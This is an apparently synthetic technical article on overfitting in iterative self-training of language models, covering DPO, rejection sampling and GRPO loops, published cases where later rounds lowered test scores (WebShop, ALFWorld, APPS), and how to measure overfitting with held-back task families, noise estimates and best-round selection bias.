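# Overfitting when a language model is trained in repeated rounds on its own attempts at a small set of tasks

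## How a model is trained in rounds on its own attempts

A language model can improve by practising on a set of tasks. It attempts the tasks, a program scores the attempts, and further training makes attempts like the better ones more likely. The improved model then tries the tasks again. Researchers use such loops to teach models to do mathematics, write programs and operate websites, because tasks and a scorer are much easier to supply than expert solutions. When the tasks are few and the same ones return every round, results on new tasks often rise for one to four rounds and then fall. The usual explanation is overfitting, meaning that the model has adapted to its practice tasks in ways that do not carry over to new ones.

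### One round, followed through one task

WebShop is a simulated shopping site with about 1.8 million real products. Researchers use it to train and test agents, which are models that act step by step and read the result of each action. One task is to buy a hair growth treatment in the colour "3pc" for less than 40 dollars. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) includes two trajectories (full records of an attempt) for this task. They come from two differently trained agents, but we can treat them here as two attempts by one model.

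In the first attempt, the agent searches, opens a set priced at $15.99 and buys it at once. In the second, it opens the same product page, clicks the "3pcs" option and buys. WebShop scores only the purchase. The score is the share of the buyer's requirements (attributes, options, price limit) that the product meets, multiplied by a factor for how well the product type matches. The first attempt scores 0.5 because the agent never chose the option, and the second scores 1.0.

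These two attempts make a preference pair, in which the second is chosen and the first is rejected. If both had scored the same, the task would yield no pair. Loops differ in where the chosen and rejected attempts come from. Song and colleagues let the agent attempt each task once and pair the result with an expert trajectory for that task, produced by a person or GPT-4. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, take almost everything from the model itself. In each round, the model generates 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics questions, and they form ten pairs of a right and a wrong solution per question, for a total of 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.

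The round ends with training on the pairs, often for several epochs (passes over the data). The new model then replaces the old one in generating attempts, and the next round starts with the same request for a hair growth treatment.

Running several rounds takes more resources than sampling one large batch, so it is worthwhile only if it produces a better model. In the experiment of Pang and colleagues, the model scored 74.8% on the test questions after one round on twice as many pairs, and 78.0% after two ordinary rounds. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, also found that more rounds helped on competition mathematics, though by less. Their model scored 40.3% after one round with triple the solutions and 41.9% after three rounds. An updated model makes different mistakes from its predecessor, and only new attempts reveal them.

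### The DPO loss, the reference model and beta

Most loops built on preference pairs use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived as a shortcut around reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. It starts from how far training has moved the log-probability of an attempt $y$ away from a baseline:

$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

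The loss on one pair is then

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

and training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs. Here $x$ is the task, $y_w$ the chosen attempt and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to attempt $y$. For an agent, this covers only the words and actions the agent produced, not the web pages it read. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy that supplies the baseline. The logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ (beta) is a positive constant.

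The DPO loss falls when the model raises the probability of the chosen attempt, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises that of the rejected one. The loss uses only which attempt scored higher, so a pair scored 1.0 and 0.5 counts as much as a pair scored 1.0 and 0. Because it depends only on the difference between the two changes, the loss can also fall while the chosen attempt becomes less likely, as long as the rejected attempt's probability falls by a larger factor. A lower DPO loss therefore doesn't guarantee more successful attempts.

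Beta sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the reference model. When a round begins, the two are usually identical, so $\Delta$ is 0 for both attempts and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen attempt by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5. With beta at 0.1, the quantity inside $\sigma$, called the margin, is 1.0 and the loss is 0.31, so the pair still changes the weights. With beta at 0.5, the margin is 5.0 and the loss is below 0.01, so the pair barely changes them. A higher beta therefore brings the loss close to zero after a smaller departure from the reference. Song and colleagues used 0.1 for WebShop and 0.5 for ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The loss never reaches zero at any beta, so the margin can always grow.

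In the original method, the reference model is the starting model and stays fixed during training. When training in repeated rounds, Song and colleagues and Pang and colleagues both replace it at the start of each round with the previous round's model. This resets the margin on every pair to zero, including pairs the model already ranks correctly. Beta limits how far the model moves within a round, but not how far it is from the starting model after five rounds.

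### Three loops side by side

DPO is one of three common ways to train a model on its scored attempts. The simplest is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the attempts that a check found correct. Singh and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each mathematics problem per round and kept at most ten correct ones, so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. They also restarted from the original model every round.

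Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) continuously samples new attempts during training and scores them with an automatic check. Its most common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of attempts at one task. It computes a weight for each attempt by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

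| Loop | What it keeps from a failed attempt | When a task teaches nothing | How often it samples afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Nothing | Every attempt fails | Once per round |
| Rounds of DPO | The rejected half of a pair | All attempts score the same | Once per round |
| RLVR with GRPO | A negative weight | All attempts score the same | Every training step, or every few |

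The last column is a sliding scale. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied the number of weight updates between refreshes of the sampling model while training an 8-billion-parameter model on about 260,000 mathematics problems. DPO on attempts from the starting model alone scored 53.7% on a standard test. Refreshing every 100 updates gave 58.9%, refreshing at every update gave 58.7%, and GRPO gave 58.1%. With this many problems, refreshing the sampling model improved the score considerably, but the frequency of refreshes and the choice between the two losses made little difference.

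*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared training methods on the same small set of 73 counting problems, each of which the base model solved some of the time. On 300 new problems, the base model scored 67.3%. Rejection sampling scored 66.9% with a single draw of attempts and 70.1% with three, while GRPO, with a new draw at each of 300 steps, scored 77.8%. Only GRPO used failed attempts, but it also had a higher learning rate and more attempts, so the comparison doesn't show whether the failed attempts helped. The gain from three draws is close to the 2.3-point change in score when the same model ran on another machine.

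Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) report a contrary result in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. A refined form of rejection sampling averaged 56.1% on three mathematics tests, compared with 56.3% for GRPO and 48.8% for repeated rounds of DPO. The rejection sampling loop generated new attempts at every iteration and drew on about 860,000 problems. Under those conditions, discarding failed attempts seems to lower accuracy only slightly. Neither experiment separates the effect of the number of tasks from that of sampling frequency, so how much each contributes is still unknown.

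### What overfitting means when the attempts are always new

A model overfits, in the sense used here, when further training raises its score on the tasks it trains on while its score on held-back tasks of the same kind stalls or falls. The definition needs both scores. If both level off, the model has merely stopped learning, and if both fall, something else has gone wrong, such as unstable optimization. Singh and colleagues plotted the two together and saw the training score climb steadily from round to round while the test score did not keep pace. (They also write of "task-specific" overfitting for a different fault, the loss of skill at other kinds of task.)

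The model can overfit even though it writes new answers every round, because the tasks stay the same. It doesn't need a fixed set of answers to memorise, as it would in ordinary supervised training. The request for a hair growth treatment leads to the same search results and the same product page each time, so the model can get better at it by learning to match that wording to that product. Checking a product's options before buying is a more general habit, but both habits can raise the score, so the score alone can't show which one the model has learned.

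Elementary statistics makes the point sharper. Take a fixed model, $n$ tasks drawn at random and $m$ attempts at each, and use the average score to estimate how the model does on all tasks of that kind. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{V_{\text{tasks}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{attempts}}}{n\,m}$$

where $V_{\text{tasks}}$ measures how much tasks differ from one another and $V_{\text{attempts}}$ how much attempts at one task differ. More attempts shrink the second term only. The same holds for the average direction in which training pushes the weights. In the larger of Chaudhry's comparisons each method had 19,200 attempts to work with, but they came from 100 tasks, and as a sample of what the model will meet later they remain a sample of 100.

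### Tasks, attempts and environments

It helps, then, to keep three quantities apart when someone describes a training set as small.

The number of attempts per task is the easiest to increase, since this requires only more computing time. With more attempts, the model is more likely to succeed at least once on a hard task or fail at least once on an easy one, and so to get any training signal from it, but the range of tasks stays the same. When *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) raised the number of attempts per training step from one to four, the model reached a near-perfect score on its training tasks in about 100 steps instead of 200, but its score on test tasks did not improve.

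Tasks take more work to produce than attempts, because someone has to write each task and supply a way to check it. The model also learns little from tasks it always solves or always fails, so the useful set is smaller than the full set. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) makes this point about GRPO training on 919 programming tasks. The useful set can shrink further during training. In Chaudhry's runs on tasks of mixed difficulty, just over a quarter of the groups of attempts provided no training signal during the first 25 steps. Over the final 25 steps, between 61% and 70% of them provided none.

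An environment is the setting in which tasks take place, such as a shopping site, a simulated house, or a generator of one type of puzzle. WebShop has well over a thousand training tasks, but they all take place on one site with one search box and one way to buy. An agent can do well on new WebShop tasks without learning much about shopping elsewhere, and a test on held-back tasks from the same site will not reveal this gap. Researchers still work with few environments. For example, *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses five, including WebShop and ALFWorld. By contrast, *RLVE* (2025) assembles 400 problem generators and holds back 50 whole generators for testing, with 50 problems from each.

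Some evidence suggests that a variety of environments helps in its own right. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared 20,000 synthetic problems spread over four environments with 25,000 real programming-contest problems. The smaller, more varied set gave better results on mathematics tests outside the training domain, and on programming it raised pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The two sets also contained different kinds of problems, so the number of environments may not account for all of the improvement.

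### The warning

*Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024) notes among its limitations that when training data is limited, which it calls quite common, "iterative preference learning on self-generated samples can lead to overfitting." The agent, built on a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 1,624 shopping tasks, 2,851 household tasks and 1,500 database queries. In each round, it started from intermediate points along expert trajectories and continued on its own. Where its continuation did clearly worse than the expert's, the two became a pair. Training combined DPO on whole trajectories and on these continuations with supervised fine-tuning on the successful ones. The updated agent then repeated the process on the same tasks.

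Test scores fell by the fifth round on all three sets, which the authors tentatively attribute to too much exploration of the training set. Song and colleagues had already explained declines in their own loop in much the same way, saying that the fixed expert trajectories and tasks limited how many different pairs later rounds could produce. Both groups suggested that GPT-4 might supply more variety. But both papers report round-by-round scores only for test tasks. Without matching scores on training tasks, overfitting remains a plausible but untested explanation for the decline.

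## When later rounds made models worse

Test scores have fallen in later rounds for agents, programming models, chatbots and image generators. In the best-known cases, the model practised every round on the same set of at most a few thousand tasks. Other models reused their tasks for up to six rounds without a decline. Comparing the two groups helps show how much of the drop in scores a shortage of tasks can explain.

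### Agents that practised on a fixed set of tasks

Song and colleagues trained agents built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model in three simulated environments. They used 1,938 practice tasks in WebShop, 3,321 in ALFWorld and 1,483 in ScienceWorld, a text-based world of school science experiments. In each environment, the agent first learned to imitate expert trajectories and then began its rounds of DPO.

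Two rounds of DPO training raised the average score on 200 new WebShop shopping tasks from 63.1 to 67.4 out of 100. On ScienceWorld tasks with unfamiliar details, such as boiling lead after training on boiling water, the average rose from 53.0 to 65.0. Further rounds brought no lasting improvement on either benchmark, and scores began to decline. On ALFWorld, the agent did best after one round, succeeding on 68.6% of familiar kinds of task, up from 60.0%. After the second and third rounds, it did worse than before any DPO training.

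In *Watch Every Step!*, Xiong and colleagues give test scores for each of five rounds. The ALFWorld column covers 134 tasks unlike those in training, and the other two columns cover 200 tasks each.

| Round | WebShop | Database queries | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | 60.2 | 54.9 | 67.2 |
| 1 | 63.6 | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| 2 | 63.7 | 58.2 | 70.2 |
| 3 | 68.2 | 59.2 | **74.7** |
| 4 | **71.3** | **61.3** | 73.5 |
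| 5 | 68.1 | 57.9 | 71.4 |

Scores rose for four rounds on shopping and database queries and for three on household tasks, then fell, though every column ends above its starting score. A single round can be misleading. On shopping, the second round added 0.1 points and the next two added 7.6. The falls may also be misleading, because the test sets are so small that a loss of about three points means only four to seven tasks.

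Both groups blame overfitting to a limited set of training tasks. For ALFWorld, Song and colleagues also blame the reward, which records only whether the agent finished the task. WebShop and ScienceWorld give partial credit, so a near miss can score higher than a complete failure.

### Training scores up, test scores down

Singh and colleagues recorded scores on the training tasks as well, so their study is the clearest case of overfitting. They ran rejection-sampling fine-tuning on two sets of tasks: 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS dataset. In each round, the model wrote 64 programs for every APPS problem.

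On both sets, the training score rose by about the same amount every round. The MATH test score also rose, but its gains after the first round were small. It reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. The APPS test score fell in round two, and so did the score on HumanEval, a separate collection of programming problems.

The authors suspect overfitting to a small set of problems and point out that APPS has about a third as many as MATH. But APPS problems also require programs rather than answers, and the plots of training and test scores come from a large version of Google's PaLM 2 model for MATH and a smaller one for APPS.

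Singh and colleagues restarted from the original model in every round, so the APPS decline can't come from weight changes that build up across rounds. Only the solutions that the first round's model wrote for the training problems carried over to the next round. All of them had passed the unit tests, but a program can pass a handful of tests and still be wrong, so some of the solutions may have taught the next model errors that the tests missed.

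### Wrong labels, easy tasks and weak models

An experiment with a chatbot shows how much such errors can matter. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 12,000 examples from a collection of conversations. After each round, the model wrote new responses, a separate reward model scored them, and the scores determined which response in each pair was labeled chosen and which rejected. Fu and Xue then swapped the labels in 10% of the pairs to imitate the mistakes in real preference data.

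With ordinary DPO, the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4.1-nano fell from 28.7% after the second round to 23.4% after the third. Its responses' average score from the reward model that had labelled its training data also fell, from 0.621 to 0.589. The model is therefore unlikely to have simply learned to exploit that reward model's quirks.

Fu and Xue repeated the experiment with different shares of swapped labels. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred the trained model's responses to those of the model before DPO.

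| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

When no labels were swapped, the model improved in all three rounds on the same prompts, so the decline came from the wrong labels, not a shortage of prompts. Fu and Xue argue that the errors accumulate because each round's model becomes the reference model for the next. Three rounds may be too few to reveal a slower decline from reusing the prompts, but their result shows that a decline is not always caused by overfitting to the tasks.

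Another possible cause is a surplus of easy examples. *Beyond Human Data* limited the number of solutions per problem for this reason, but a limit doesn't help with hard problems that the model never solves. *Better, Faster* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for five rounds and tested it on medical exam questions. Two loops based on rejection sampling, including Singh and colleagues' design, improved at first and then declined. A third loop, which collected more solutions to difficult problems, improved in every round, though by less each time. The paper suggests that the first two may have overfitted to easily learned samples. If so, the mix of solved tasks mattered as well as their number.

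The starting model also matters. *EvoCoT* (2025) applied one method to several models for up to three rounds. In each round, a model wrote reasoning to connect questions with their known answers, then trained on it in stages of increasing difficulty. A 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained for reasoning rose from an average of 63.6 to 66.7 in two rounds and then stopped improving. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 51.2 to 53.5, then slipped to 52.9. Llama 3.1-8B gained slightly in the first round, declined in the second and dropped to 19.3 in the third. The paper's tentative explanation is that this model couldn't write good enough reasoning to learn from, a problem that more tasks of the same kind would not obviously solve.

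### Small and uneven declines

Elsewhere the decline is slight, or affects only some of the scores. In *BideDPO*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator to follow a written description and a depth map, which specifies how far away each part of the scene should be. In each round, the latest generator produced 5,000 samples for the training data. Of 100 test images, 84 matched their descriptions after round one, 85 after round two, 88 after round three and 86 after round four. The error in following the depth map also grew in round four, from 159.6 to 166.3, which left it slightly above its level after round one.

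A language model wrote the image prompts for this loop, so the researchers were not limited to a fixed set of human-written tasks. The loop is therefore a weak example of task scarcity, but it shows that a loop can stop improving even when a program can produce more training material on demand.

*Supplement Generation Training for Enhancing Agentic Task Performance* (2026) ran ten rounds of DPO, more than most papers do. It trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write supplementary text that helps a second model with its task. The average score over five tests was highest after round five. Further rounds still helped on HotpotQA, a test of questions that require several facts, but other scores fluctuated after round six. The paper interprets the fluctuation as a sign of overfitting, but unstable training could equally explain it.

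A drop in one round is not always the start of a decline. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) averaged three training runs for each of several preference-training methods, which makes a chance result less likely. In the third round, INPO fell from 52.37% to 50.83% on Arena-Hard, a test of chatbot responses, while DENPO gained about two points. XPO lost ground in round two on both versions of a different chatbot test, then recovered in round three. Stopping after two rounds, or using only one of these tests, would have led to different conclusions about which methods decline.

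### Loops that levelled off or kept improving

Pang and colleagues used the same questions in every round and saw no decline in any of three subjects. They trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model separately on school mathematics, science and competition mathematics.

| Subject | Training questions | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | about 7,500 | 55.6% | 73.1% | 78.0% | 81.1% | 81.6% |
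| Science | about 7,700 | 77.8% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.7% | – |
| Competition mathematics | about 7,500 | 12.5% | 17.7% | 19.9% | 20.8% | – |

The gains shrink in every row. In school mathematics, they fell from 17.5 points in the first round to 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 in the next three. Pang and colleagues take this as a sign of an upper limit, especially because the questions never changed. In science, the number of training pairs also fell, from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000, because the model no longer gave any wrong answers to many of the questions. To get more wrong answers in the later rounds, they raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more varied.

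The science questions are multiple choice, usually with four options, so a model that guesses will be right about a quarter of the time. Some of the chosen attempts therefore probably reached the right answer through bad reasoning, but scores still rose for three rounds. These errors did less harm than the swapped labels of Fu and Xue, perhaps because the final answer in the chosen attempt was always correct.

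In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that already specialised in mathematics for six rounds on the same 8,000 competition problems. Its average score on five tests rose from 32.0% to 48.2%, with most of the improvement in the first three rounds, after which the scores nearly levelled off. The researchers then raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 for two rounds and to 1.2 for the last, and report additional gains. In a second experiment, they also updated the reward model that selected the pairs in each round. The average test score rose from 62.7 after the first round to 65.8 after the third.

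Other recent loops had mostly levelled off when they ended:

- *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) took a 3-billion-parameter model from 55.5% to 58.6%, 61.2%, 62.1% and 61.0% on competition mathematics over four rounds. The last score is lower than the one before it but well above the start.
- *OptProver* (2026) repeatedly trained a model on its own successful mathematical proofs. Its largest improvement came in the first round, and later rounds added less and less, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of the problems that remained.
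- *APT* (2025), which uses preference training to correct a specialist model's weaknesses, also reports smaller gains after the first round, in three subject areas.

*ImProver 2* (2026) falls between these loops and the declining ones. Its model rewrites formal mathematical proofs to make them shorter, more modular or less dependent on other results. Scores for reducing dependence peaked after two rounds, and scores for length and modularity peaked after three. In later rounds, scores levelled off or got worse, which the paper calls saturation. Once the model had learned the most common and useful kinds of rewriting, further rounds seemed to yield fewer new improvements and narrower or noisier examples.

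Saturation alone explains why scores stop rising, since a model can't learn much from tasks it has mastered. For scores to fall, training on the remaining data must also make the model worse. Noisy examples or overfitting could do that, and test scores aren't enough to tell which is responsible.

### Is a shortage of tasks the cause?

Only Singh and colleagues' APPS result combines a rising training score with a falling test score. The gap between their training and test scores also widened on MATH, but the test score was still improving. Song and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues, *Supplement Generation Training for Enhancing Agentic Task Performance* and *Better, Faster* all infer overfitting from how test scores changed over the rounds. Fu and Xue have experimental evidence for a cause other than overfitting.

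The best argument that too few tasks cause the decline comes from comparing experiments. The three that reported clear declines and blamed a small training set used sets of 1,483 to 3,321 tasks. Models trained on 7,500 to 8,000 mathematics or science questions kept improving or levelled off. Above that range, more tasks may matter less. Tu and colleagues compared their model, which averaged 48.2%, with another group's, which averaged 47.0%. The other group started from the same base model and trained it in rounds of DPO on about 200,000 questions.

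But the small and large sets also contain different kinds of tasks. Most of the small sets are for agents, which must choose a series of actions, while most of the large ones consist of questions with a single final answer. In every round, the agents also learned from expert trajectories for the same tasks, whereas Pang and colleagues took nearly all their chosen and rejected attempts from the latest model. Any of these differences could have affected how soon scores fell.

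Comparisons within a single paper give less support to the scarcity explanation. In Song and colleagues' experiment, performance declined first and furthest on ALFWorld, even though it had the most tasks. ALFWorld also had the most tasks in Xiong and colleagues' experiment and again peaked first, although the drop from round three to round four amounts to fewer than two test tasks. Only the comparison of APPS with MATH fits the explanation, with performance declining first on the smaller set.

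ALFWorld's all-or-nothing reward may account for its poor result. When a task is either passed or failed, it normally yields a pair only if the agent fails and the expert succeeds. Song and colleagues' agent failed 40% of familiar test tasks before DPO. At the same rate, its 3,321 training tasks would have produced about 1,300 pairs in the first round, so ALFWorld didn't necessarily have more pairs than WebShop, even though it had more tasks. The chosen half of each pair would also have been an expert trajectory that the agent had already learned to imitate.

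Song and colleagues also found that, with this reward, proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reduced the same starting agent's success rate on ALFWorld from 60.0% to 22.1%. They attribute the drop to the instability of reinforcement learning, which they expect to be worse when the reward is only pass or fail. Yet Pang and colleagues and Singh and colleagues also scored each attempt at a mathematics problem as right or wrong, and their models' test scores kept rising. They sampled 20 to 32 attempts per problem in each round, whereas the ALFWorld agent made one attempt per task. A pass-or-fail reward may therefore be harmful mainly when there are few attempts to compare.

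In the two ALFWorld experiments, Xiong and colleagues' agent improved for three rounds, while Song and colleagues' improved for only one. Xiong and colleagues had fewer tasks (2,851) and used a Llama 2 model of the same size with the same pass-or-fail reward, but their loop also compared attempts from intermediate steps and included supervised fine-tuning. The design of the loop could therefore delay the decline by two rounds with about the same number of tasks. Fu and Xue changed the outcome by varying the share of swapped labels, and *EvoCoT* found different outcomes with different starting models, also without adding tasks.

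A small task set could still make each of these problems worse. The few tasks that still produce pairs have more influence on each update, and a task with a faulty check can skew training each time it is reused. This is plausible, but the experiments above don't isolate the effect of set size.

Researchers could test directly whether a shortage of tasks causes the decline by training the same model for several rounds on, say, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tasks of one kind, with the same total number of attempts, and recording both training and test scores. If it does, the model trained on the smallest set should reach its best test score first and show the widest gap between training and test scores. Such experiments are rare. Singh and colleagues varied the number of MATH questions but trained for only one round at each size, so their results can't show whether a larger set postpones the decline.

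## Measuring whether a model has overfitted

To tell whether a model has overfitted, the person running the training has to divide the tasks before the first round, record several scores after every round, and know how much a score can change by chance.

### Dividing the tasks before round one

The tasks should go into three sets. The model practises on the training set. The validation set guides decisions, such as which round's model to keep. The test set should be used only once, after those decisions are final, to score the chosen model.

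A random split of individual tasks is not enough. Two WebShop requests may describe the same hair growth treatment in different words. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a model that has memorised the product will pass both. It is safer to group the tasks into families that share whatever the model could memorise, such as a product category, a database or a puzzle generator, and keep some whole families out of training. ALFWorld, for example, has six types of household task, so someone could train on four, use heating tasks for validation and save cooling tasks for the final test.

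Some tasks from the four practised types should stay out of training too. Otherwise a poor score on heating could mean either that the model had overfitted to its particular tasks or that it had never learned anything useful for heating. That leaves three scores to record after each round:

- the training score, on the tasks the model practises on
- the validation score, on held-back tasks from the same families
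- the unseen-family score, on validation tasks from families the model never practises on

If the training score rises while the validation score falls, the model has overfitted to its training tasks. If the training and validation scores both rise while the score on unseen task families falls, the model has become specialised in the families it was trained on.

Measuring the training score takes almost no extra compute, because the model attempts every training task at the start of the next round anyway. The held-back tasks need the same temperature, step limit and number of attempts as the training tasks, or the gap between the scores will partly reflect the different settings. All three scores also need to be measured before round one, because the training tasks may be easier to begin with, and a gap may be a sign of overfitting only if it has grown since then. The size of the gap is not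 enough on its own, because it grows by five points whether the training score rises by five or the validation score falls by five while the other stays the same, and the model has got worse at new tasks only if the validation score fell.

### How much of a change is noise

Xiong and colleagues tested their shopping agent on 200 tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. With an average score of 0.71, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is at most

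$$\sqrt{\frac{0.71 \times (1 - 0.71)}{200}} \approx 0.032$$

or 3.2 points. This is an upper limit because scores with a given average vary most when each is either 0 or 1, and WebShop gives partial credit. The agent's last drop, from 71.3 to 68.1, was also 3.2 points. Since both scores are uncertain, the standard error of the difference could be as high as 4.6 points if the errors were independent.

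Scores also fell between rounds four and five on database queries and household tasks. If the two rounds were equally good, scores would fall on all three datasets by chance one time in eight. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that when two models answer the same questions, the standard error of the difference is usually close to that of a single score. By this rule of thumb, the three falls are about 1.0, 1.0 and 0.6 standard errors. Wang recommends combining such figures by adding them and dividing by the square root of their number, which gives 1.5. Two equally good rounds would produce a combined fall at least that large about 7% of the time. The three datasets together therefore make a real decline fairly likely, although none does alone. The calculation is rough because Wang's rule comes from tests with right-or-wrong answers.

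A paired comparison counts the tasks that changed from failure to success and those that changed the other way, which makes better use of the same tasks than comparing two averages. In *Agentic-OPD* (Bian, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a model was tested on 2,000 questions before and after some further training. It answered 60 that it had previously missed and missed 45 that it had previously answered, so its score rose by 0.75 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 points, while using only the 105 questions that changed gives √105 / 2,000, or 0.5 points. The gain is then 1.5 standard errors, but even this overstates the evidence for improvement, because the researchers had picked the best-scoring version of the model on the same questions.

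Making several attempts at each task also helps. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison can reliably detect only differences of 11 points or more. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with many attempts per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. The benefit depends on how much of the noise comes from the model's varying answers and how much from the choice of tasks. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the choice of problems typically contributed less than half as much noise as the varying answers. If WebShop had the same ratio, eight attempts at each of the 200 tasks would cut the standard error of a paired difference from 3.2 points to about 1.8, and further attempts could not bring it below about 1.4.

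These formulas underestimate the noise when some tasks are similar, because a model tends to pass or fail similar tasks together. If the 200 tasks came from 20 families of ten similar tasks, with a correlation of 0.2 between scores in the same family, the standard error would rise from 3.2 to 5.4 points. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, can calculate both paired intervals and standard errors that account for this clustering.

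None of this accounts for the randomness of training. With a different random seed, the model samples different attempts, which produce different pairs, and the differences carry over into later rounds. A large enough test could show that one particular round-five model is worse than the round-four model before it, but only repeated runs can show whether round five is usually worse. Repeated runs don't replace a large test set because, as Wang points out, if every run is tested on the same questions, the spread between runs doesn't include the luck of which questions were chosen.

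### Picking the best round

Xiong and colleagues report the "best performance across all iterations" for both their own loop and Song and colleagues' loop. They list training and test tasks for each environment but no validation tasks. The scores in their main comparison (71.3, 61.3 and 74.7) are the highest test scores of any round. Xiong and colleagues therefore appear to have used the same tasks to choose the round and to score it.

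Choosing the round with the highest test score can inflate the reported result. Suppose that five rounds produce equally good models and that their test scores have independent errors, with a standard error of 3.2 points. The highest of the five scores will be, on average, 1.16 standard errors above the true value, or about 3.7 points too high. Real errors are not independent, because every round is tested on the same 200 tasks. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the inflation would be about 2.6 points.

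Xiong and colleagues' agent gained 11.1 points on WebShop, well above either figure, so the loop clearly helped. Its lead over Song and colleagues' agent is harder to judge because it is only 3.9 points, but both scores come from a best round, so some of the inflation should cancel out.

Picking the best round can also make a decline appear where there is none. If five rounds are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will come before the last round in four cases out of five. On average, it will be about 4.7 points above the mean of the other four rounds. So once a loop has levelled off, we should usually expect to see a peak followed by a drop, even if the model hasn't changed.

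Experiments confirm this inflation, though its size varies. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that reporting the best candidate's score on the same data used to choose it inflated the score by 1.5 points with three candidates and 4.0 points with 50. In a survey of ordinary machine learning, *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that using test data to decide when to stop training inflated results on 76% of 2,047 datasets. The average effect was small, 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1.

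Setting aside even a few tasks for testing removes most of the error in measuring a model's progress. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied loops that repeatedly try a change and keep it if the score improves. After 19 generations, the loops' own estimates of progress were too high. Testing the first and last versions on 64 unused items removed this bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The check took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop used.

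Choosing a model by its score on a set of tasks can inflate that score. This inflation can be measured even when there are too few tasks for separate validation and test sets. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) splits the held-back tasks into halves, chooses a model on one half and scores it on both. The difference between the two scores, averaged over many random splits, estimates the inflation.

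### Rising accuracy and falling variety

Accuracy on new tasks can rise while the model gets worse in other ways. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) looked for such losses in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The training tasks covered common-sense questions, school mathematics, competition mathematics and short programs. In the first round, the models learned from supplied solutions. In each later round, they wrote 50 answers to every problem and were trained on them in one of three ways: supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, or alternating rounds of the two.

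In all three loops, single-answer accuracy generally rose, then levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. On school mathematics, Mistral-7B went from 61.8% after the first round to 72.8% in the best round of the alternating loop. On programming, with only 374 training problems, its best result was 37.0%, up from 35.2%. Wu and colleagues attribute this small gain to the models' lack of specialised training in programming, but the small number of problems may also have contributed.

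Wu and colleagues then examined Mistral-7B in three ways. First, they took the test problems that a later model solved and the first-round model did not, and gave the first-round model up to 64 tries at each. It solved nearly all of them. They conclude that the later rounds mostly taught the model to choose the right answer from those it could already produce. The test is somewhat lenient because the common-sense questions are multiple choice, so 64 guesses will almost always include the right option. The first-round model may also have missed some of the other problems by chance, despite usually solving them.

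Second, they measured the variety of the 50 answers to each problem by counting distinct word sequences, comparing meanings and, in mathematics, counting distinct equations. All three measures of variety fell over the rounds, among both correct and incorrect answers. DPO preserved slightly more variety of meaning than supervised fine-tuning.

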